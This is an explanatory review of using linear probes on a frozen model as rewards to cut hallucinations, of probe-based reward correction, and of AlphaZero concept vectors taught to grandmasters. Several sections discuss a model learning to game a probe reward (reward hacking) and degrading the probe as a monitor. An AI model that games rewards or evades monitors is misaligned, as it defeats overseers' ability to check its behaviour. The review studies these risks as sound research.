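On held-out data, the probe that flags wrong claims had an AUROC of 0.94, and Prasad and colleagues report that all four probes were well calibrated. For the first, this means Gemini judged about 70% of the claims given a probability of 0.7 to be wrong. Calibration matters because the reward is a probability. If a probe stays calibrated, a higher average reward means that Gemini would accept more of the responses. But a probe that is calibrated on one model's responses may not stay calibrated after the model changes.

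In the final test, with corrections placed in the text, 85% of the probes' alarms were correct, and they caught 56% of the hallucinations.

For one baseline, Prasad and colleagues trained Gemma to imitate the labelled corrections and retractions without reinforcement learning. With the same probes running, hallucinations fell by 39%, but the model made no fewer errors on its own. They tested this baseline with only one random seed.

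The researchers also compared probe scores with Gemma's own 1-to-10 ratings for choosing among candidate responses from the untrained model. With one candidate per flagged error, Gemma properly resolved 17% of the errors that the probes had caught. With 256 candidates, this rose to 34% when the researchers chose by probe score and to 22% when they chose by Gemma's ratings. In an earlier version of the project, training on Gemma's ratings made the model hallucinate more.

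The probes were trained on hundreds of thousands of labels from Gemini, while Gemma was given only an instruction, so a text classifier trained on the same labels would be a fairer comparison.

Prasad and colleagues estimate that the probe-based rewards cost about $3,800 over the first 300 training steps, and that using Gemini instead would have cost about $344,000 for web searches alone. Neither figure includes labelling the probes' training data, for which Gemini checked the five million claims twice, in batches of ten, and graded about 660,000 corrections and retractions. At the same price per search and one search per request, this labelling would cost about $58,000. Including it would make the probe-based rewards five to six times cheaper for a single training run, rather than 90 times, although the same probes could be used for later runs.

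### Why the probes read a frozen model

During training, the student writes a response, a frozen copy of the original Gemma processes it, and the probes score the frozen copy's activations. The reward therefore depends only on the text of the response. If the probes read the student's own activations, the reward could also change because the student represented the same text differently, which would not make the response better for a reader.

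The frozen copy and its probes together work as a model that scores text. Because the copy is frozen, training cannot make the score unreliable by changing how the copy represents text, but the student can still learn to write responses that the probes overrate.

To test whether training had made the probes less reliable, Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among the student's responses, once with the frozen model's activations and once with the student's own. The student properly resolved about 55% of the detected errors with either set of activations. When corrections were not placed in the text, the probes that find and flag claims detected 61% of hallucinations in the student's answers and 62% in the original model's.

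### When a measure becomes a target

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, training a model against a probe can improve the probe score without improving the model's behaviour. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that a probe's accuracy before training is a poor guide to how well it works during training.

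Critics applied this objection to Goodfire's work. The LessWrong post *Goodfire and training on interpretability* states a general rule that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. A developer who trains on a probe might then fail to improve the model and also lose the probe as a monitor.

Prasad and colleagues reply that the frozen model and the checks on readability and specificity reduce this risk, and that their results show these safeguards worked. They argue that, in their setting, the student found it easier to learn the intended behaviour than to evade the probe, but accept that this might change with more training. The evidence supports their reply for one model over 360 steps, since Gemini's grades improved along with the probes' scores.

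The intended behaviour may have been unusually easy to learn. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden*, a LessWrong post that defends some training on activations, suggests that a model can easily state the facts it knows and admit ignorance otherwise. A task that the student could not do well honestly would be a harder test of the probe.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) instead proposes adapting the reward model to the student's activations as they change during training, so that the student cannot keep exploiting a fixed pattern. This method gives up the protection of a frozen reader.

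### A correct score can still leave something out

Even a probe that tracks its label well may reward too narrow a goal. In *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck*, Wolf, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained models to write practice tasks for another model, the solver. For mathematics and programming puzzles, a task counted as useful if the solver succeeded on one to three of eight attempts. Running the solver on every new task would take a lot of compute, so they used a probe on a frozen model to predict whether each task was useful.

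Wolf and colleagues evaluated the trained model by running the solver on its new tasks, not by using the probe. The share of useful programming puzzles had risen from 10% to 20% for the smaller of two solvers. But 74% of the tasks were about one topic, sorting and ordering, compared with 32% for the most common topic before training. Each task could be of the right difficulty while the collection became less varied. When the reward was the lower of two probes' scores, the most common topic still made up 69% of the tasks, and the share of useful tasks fell to 17%.

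For software tasks, in which the model inserts a bug into real code, the probe was linear. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was only 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. Still, on code from projects that neither the probe nor the model had trained on, the share of useful tasks rose from 10% to 20% in a single run. A weak probe can help because training combines many rewards, so even a slight tendency to give better tasks higher scores adds up.

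Wolf and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration were not enough for choosing a probe, so they also measured how much the reward varied across the model's own outputs. A probe might classify a varied test set well but give nearly the same score to everything the model currently writes, which would leave the model little to learn from.

### Subtracting a property from the reward

A probe can also correct another reward. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, studied training on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Such pairs can teach more than the developer intends. If preferred responses contain more bold text, for example, the model may learn to use bold text everywhere. Bhalla and colleagues look for such differences before training and then adjust the reward:

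r′ = r − λs

The corrected reward is r − λs, where r is the original reward, s is a score for the unwanted property, which can come from a linear probe, and λ sets the strength of the correction. Suppose two equally good answers earn 2.0 and 1.5 because only the first uses bold text. If a probe for bold text scores them 1 and 0, then λ = 0.5 makes both rewards 1.5. Adding the score instead of subtracting it encourages the property.

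Using a probe's score as a reward can change one property without affecting others only if that property varies independently of them. Bhalla and colleagues tried to reduce five kinds of formatting in Llama-3.1-8B, including tables, emojis and bold text. A linear probe trained to detect one kind, such as bold text, tended to detect formatted text in general, so using it to target one kind changed the others too. Training thus revealed that the probes' labels were too narrow. Features from sparse autoencoders were more specific but removed less of the formatting overall.

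Adjusting the reward worked best for refusals. Ordinary training on a public dataset of preferred and rejected responses had made several models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Of the methods compared, only adjusting the reward fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones, across four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

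It worked less well on behaviours tied to particular subjects. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop Llama-3.1-8B from learning four such behaviours, including flattering users who ask about physics and inventing web links in answers on sensitive topics. Their best method reduced all four on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. They suggest that the other three were too closely linked to more general behaviours to be separated from them.

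### Checking whether behaviour changed

*The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* recommends holding out some measures that are uncorrelated with the one used in training. If both measures missed the same problems, the held-out one would not give independent evidence, even though the model was never trained on it.

Prasad and colleagues' main test meets this standard only in part. Gemini's grades are independent of the probes' errors, so they can reveal whether the student has merely learned to get high probe scores. But the probes were trained on Gemini's labels, so the student may also have learned to write false claims that Gemini accepts. Prasad and colleagues checked more than 500 of Gemini's judgements by hand but give no error rate. A stronger check would have human experts compare answers from the original and trained models without knowing which model wrote them.

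The student model should also be tested with the probes switched off, to separate changes in the model itself from the probes' effect while it generates text. Here, the fall is 10% without the probes, compared with 58% with them. Testing the model on questions from a different source would show whether that improvement extends beyond the collection used in training.

Other measures test whether the student improved its score at the expense of something else. On its own, it made almost as many claims per answer as the original (63.4 compared with 63.6), so it had not simply become less informative. Gemini chose its answers over the original's 50.9% of the time, and its scores on most standard benchmarks stayed within one point of the original's. The largest drop was two points, on a test of general knowledge. With corrections placed in the text, about 3% of answers went off course. In one,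 the student wrote that it did not know the legal case it had been asked about and then kept contradicting itself.

None of these measures shows how often the student gives up true claims when the probes flag them. Researchers could measure this directly by marking a mix of true and false claims as doubtful and counting how many of the true ones the student stands by.

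## Teaching human experts from directions found in AlphaZero

Developers can reward a model for scoring well on a probe, and teachers can use a similar direction in a model's activations to choose lessons for people. The main experiment of this kind used AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that reached superhuman strength at chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A search procedure then uses the network to explore many sequences of moves and replies before AlphaZero chooses a move.

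### Human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) tested whether the network had learned concepts that chess players already use. Their labels came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that evaluates positions with a hand-written formula, and from 116 functions they wrote themselves, such as one that checks whether a player still has both bishops. They trained a separate linear probe for each concept, layer and stage of training, using up to 100,000 positions from human games, and compared the scores with those of probes on the raw input and on the untrained network. Probes for random labels scored zero everywhere.

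Many concepts were hard to decode until about 32,000 steps into the million-step training. After that, probe scores rose with depth through roughly the first ten of the network's 20 blocks of layers, then levelled off. AlphaZero's play changed at about the same time. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, studied games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw the probe results. He judged that AlphaZero had only a crude understanding of piece value at 16,000 steps but a solid one at 32,000. The later version won all 100 games between the two.

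McGrath and colleagues note that their method shows correlation, not causation. For example, a probe could decode Stockfish's measure of imbalance between the two sides' pieces from AlphaZero's early layers, but not from the end of its main stack. The measure also had almost no weight in a formula that predicted AlphaZero's evaluations from six such concepts. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines another chess network's behaviour more directly by measuring which concepts the network's preferred moves tend to increase.

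McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where a probe's prediction of Stockfish's total score was furthest from the actual score. In all 12 where the prediction was too favourable to White, Black was about to lose a queen in an exchange. They suggest that AlphaZero's network looks slightly ahead, which Stockfish's formula doesn't need to do because its search plays out exchanges. A probe's error can therefore indicate that the network computes a slightly different quantity from the label.

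Some concepts, including Stockfish's measure of threats, became harder to decode as AlphaZero improved. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found that in another network of grandmaster strength, accuracy for human concepts fell from up to 85% in early layers to 50% to 65% in deeper ones. The deeper layers might contain ideas that people lack, or they might store familiar ideas in a form that linear probes miss.

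### Finding a direction without labels

Because people can't label positions for a concept that nobody has named, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues used AlphaZero's own choices instead of labels in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They published a journal version as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

For a given position, AlphaZero's search produces one line that it prefers and others that it rates lower. Schut and colleagues assume that some concept explains the preference and is more strongly present along the chosen line. They look for a vector v that solves

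minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for all t and j

Here z⁺ₜ is the activation at one layer after t moves of the chosen line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ is the activation at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at step j. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, and minimising it sets most of them to zero. Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality if the plan works by preventing something. They leave out rejected lines that AlphaZero rated about as highly as the chosen one, because the choice between them may be arbitrary.

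As written, the problem has the useless solution v = 0, so a working version needs a margin, such as requiring the chosen line to score at least 1 higher than the rejected one. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the chosen line's activations minus a rejected line's are (2, 0.5) at one step and (1, −0.5) at the next. Both v = (1, 0) and v = (1, −0.2) meet the margin at both steps. The method selects (1, 0) because the absolute values of its entries add up to 1, compared with 1.2 for the other.

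Finding such a vector is weak evidence of a concept. If a line has 20 positions and rejected lines branch off at 15 points, there are at most 300 inequalities, while one of the layers studied has 16,384 dimensions. With so many more dimensions than inequalities, some vector would almost always fit even if AlphaZero had preferred a different line. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that some of their vectors apply only to a single position. A vector that separates the lines may also differ from the direction in which the network encodes the concept. The researchers tested whether adding a vector to the activations changes AlphaZero's play, but only for concepts that people had labelled, not for the new ones.

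### Teachability and novelty

To find out whether a vector applies more widely, Schut and colleagues search for other positions that fit it, which they call prototypes. A prototype must score highly, and AlphaZero's chosen line from it must score at least as high as a rejected line at every step. The researchers then test whether another network can learn from these prototypes.

The student is a version of AlphaZero saved partway through training. Schut and colleagues use the latest version whose top move matches the final AlphaZero's in fewer than 20% of the prototypes, so it can play chess but has not yet learned to play these positions as its teacher does. They train it to match the teacher's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then count how often the two networks have the same top move on the rest. This stage of the selection removed 97.6% of the candidate vectors.

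Schut and colleagues also taught students on random positions from AlphaZero's games, because almost any lesson from a stronger player might help. Students taught on prototypes learned to play new prototypes faster. After 50 passes through a small set, they reached a level that takes 10,000 to 250,000 training steps by self-play. But they also improved more on random positions than the other students did, so the prototypes may partly be better chess lessons in general. In the preprint, Schut and colleagues also made a stricter comparison by teaching students on positions selected with a random vector.

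A concept can pass this test and still be familiar to a grandmaster. The student in the published examples had trained for 16,000 steps, and Kramnik had seen only a crude understanding of the value of pieces in AlphaZero's play at that stage.

A second filter therefore tests novelty. Schut and colleagues run positions from human games and from AlphaZero's games through the network and extract the main directions from each set of activations. They try to rebuild v from the first k directions of each set, and keep v only if AlphaZero's directions give the smaller error for every k they try. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

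By this measure, a concept is novel if its direction is more typical of positions that AlphaZero reaches than of positions that people reach. People might still know the idea but seldom get the chance to use it. In the study that followed, grandmasters found AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles before they were taught anything.

### Four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues recruited four of the world's top grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. The study had three phases, which the players completed at home:

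1. For two hours, each player tried to solve 12 or 16 puzzles, four for each of three or four concepts.
2. For one hour, the player studied the same puzzles together with the lines AlphaZero had chosen.
3. For two hours, the player tried to solve new puzzles for the same concepts.

Schut and colleagues randomly divided the puzzles between the first and third phases. An answer had to match AlphaZero's move to count as correct, and according to the preprint, a correct move with the wrong reasoning counted as wrong. Each player had different concepts, 13 in all. The paper gives a total of 36 to 48 puzzles per player, but this counts the first set twice.

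| Player | Solved before | Solved after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

The paper lists a gain of 6 points for the fourth player, which would be correct for a score of 7 of 16. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept.

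Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for this average, which would put it seven standard errors above zero. That figure seems too small. Gains come in whole puzzles, and scores rose for eight concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. The standard error across concepts is therefore at least 0.32, which puts the average at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. If the concepts were independent, chance alone would still be unlikely to explain the average, but the results come from only four people. Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions need a larger one.

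The players called AlphaZero's ideas "clever" and "very nice", and described some moves as "something new" or "not natural". In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a normal developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn's advance weakened the protection of Black's king. In the line AlphaZero calculated, White later gave up the queen for a knight and a bishop and had the better position, but the same sacrifice would have lost without the pawn's advance.

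These comments are good evidence that the moves surprised strong players and made sense to them afterwards, but weaker evidence that a single concept underlies each set of puzzles. Schut and colleagues describe the concept in this example as using tactical threats to achieve long-term aims, often by improving the placement of pieces. They concede that it is "perhaps not immediately clear" what the examples of this concept have in common.

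### What practice alone could explain

Schut and colleagues taught some of their student networks on random positions to separate learning a concept from general learning, but they describe no such control group for the human players.

Practice could have helped, since by the third phase each player had spent three hours on this kind of puzzle and had seen 12 or 16 solutions. The puzzles came from positions where two versions of AlphaZero of slightly different strength disagreed about the best move, so an obvious move was probably wrong more often than usual. A player who noticed this could score higher on every concept by distrusting the first move that came to mind. The test puzzles may also have been easier by chance, since there were only about four per concept.

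Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the study may have primed the players to look for complex and counterintuitive moves. They reply that players this strong already do so routinely and are arguably less open to priming than weaker ones. That is plausible, but the first player solved none of the 12 puzzles at the start, so even someone at this level could have improved by adjusting to the format.

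People can also learn from programs like AlphaZero without concept vectors. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues, which found that human Go players improved after superhuman programs appeared, partly by breaking away from traditional strategies. The grandmasters might have learned as much from an hour studying other surprising games by AlphaZero.

### The concept, the moves or another idea

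The grandmasters imitated AlphaZero's moves on positions that Schut and colleagues had selected partly by using the vector. They never saw the vector's score or a description of the concept, and nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept. To learn a concept as the researchers define it, a player would have had to sort the puzzles into three or four groups and work out what the puzzles in each group had in common.

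The players could not have gained access to the internal quantity, because they had no access to AlphaZero's activations. They also could not have succeeded just by remembering moves, because the test positions were new. They might have learned the concept, or a different idea that recommends the same moves. For example, a player might conclude that it is best to improve a piece's position before attacking. That rule would give the right answer whenever AlphaZero prefers a quiet move, including in puzzles selected with an unrelated vector.

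The study could not distinguish these possibilities, because every test puzzle was an example of a concept the player had studied, so applying that concept everywhere did not lower a player's score. The test should also include similar positions where the concept does not apply and the natural attacking move is best. Someone who had learned only to prefer quiet moves would then do worse.

A more direct test would be to ask players to predict the vector's output. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes judging whether a person understands a machine's chess concept by how accurately they predict its value on new positions. For the concepts in the grandmaster study, players would see two lines from a new position and say which one scores higher on the vector. AlphaZero's preferred line should score lower in some of the pairs, so that players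 couldn't succeed by picking the stronger line. If players could predict the score but played no better, they would have learned the vector's pattern without learning anything useful for chess.

Even a study with four players could include a control, by comparing each player's gains across concepts. Each player could study examples of two concepts and take tests on four, with different players studying different pairs. If players improved more on the concepts they studied, that would be evidence that they learned something specific to those concepts. Equal gains on all four would suggest an effect of practice or a general change in style.

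### Later studies of people

*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) extends the search for such concepts to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. It focuses on finding and interpreting the concepts rather than teaching them to players.

Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann (2024), in *Confident Teacher, Confident Student?*, tested whether people learn from explanations in a controlled study with beginners and a much simpler task. They recruited 1,200 online workers to tell apart three similar species of wild bee. Each person classified ten photographs alone, then ten with help from an image model, then ten more alone. One of the six groups saw only the model's answer, another saw the answer and the model's confidence in it, and the other four also saw an explanation.

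One of these explanations came from a method called TCAV. It measures how sensitive a model's answer is to a change along a concept activation vector, which is the weight vector of a linear probe (Gupta and Narayanan, 2024, *A survey on Concept-Based Approaches for Model Improvement*). The bee study showed people image patches that illustrated each concept, marked green if the concept was relevant to the model's answer and red if it was not.

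People in all six groups were more accurate with the model's help, but no group was noticeably better at working alone afterwards than it had been before. The explanations did not improve accuracy during the assisted task either. When the model was wrong, people in the TCAV group agreed with it 45% of the time, compared with 47% for those who saw only its answer.

This result is weak evidence about grandmasters. The workers saw only ten photographs with help, the model's answers for some of them were wrong, and the workers may have been tired by the end, whereas the grandmasters had an hour to study lines from a program much stronger than they are. But Chiaburu and colleagues compared people who saw probe-derived explanations with people who saw only answers, and a similar comparison in chess would show whether the concept vectors help grandmasters learn more than they would from AlphaZero's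 moves alone.
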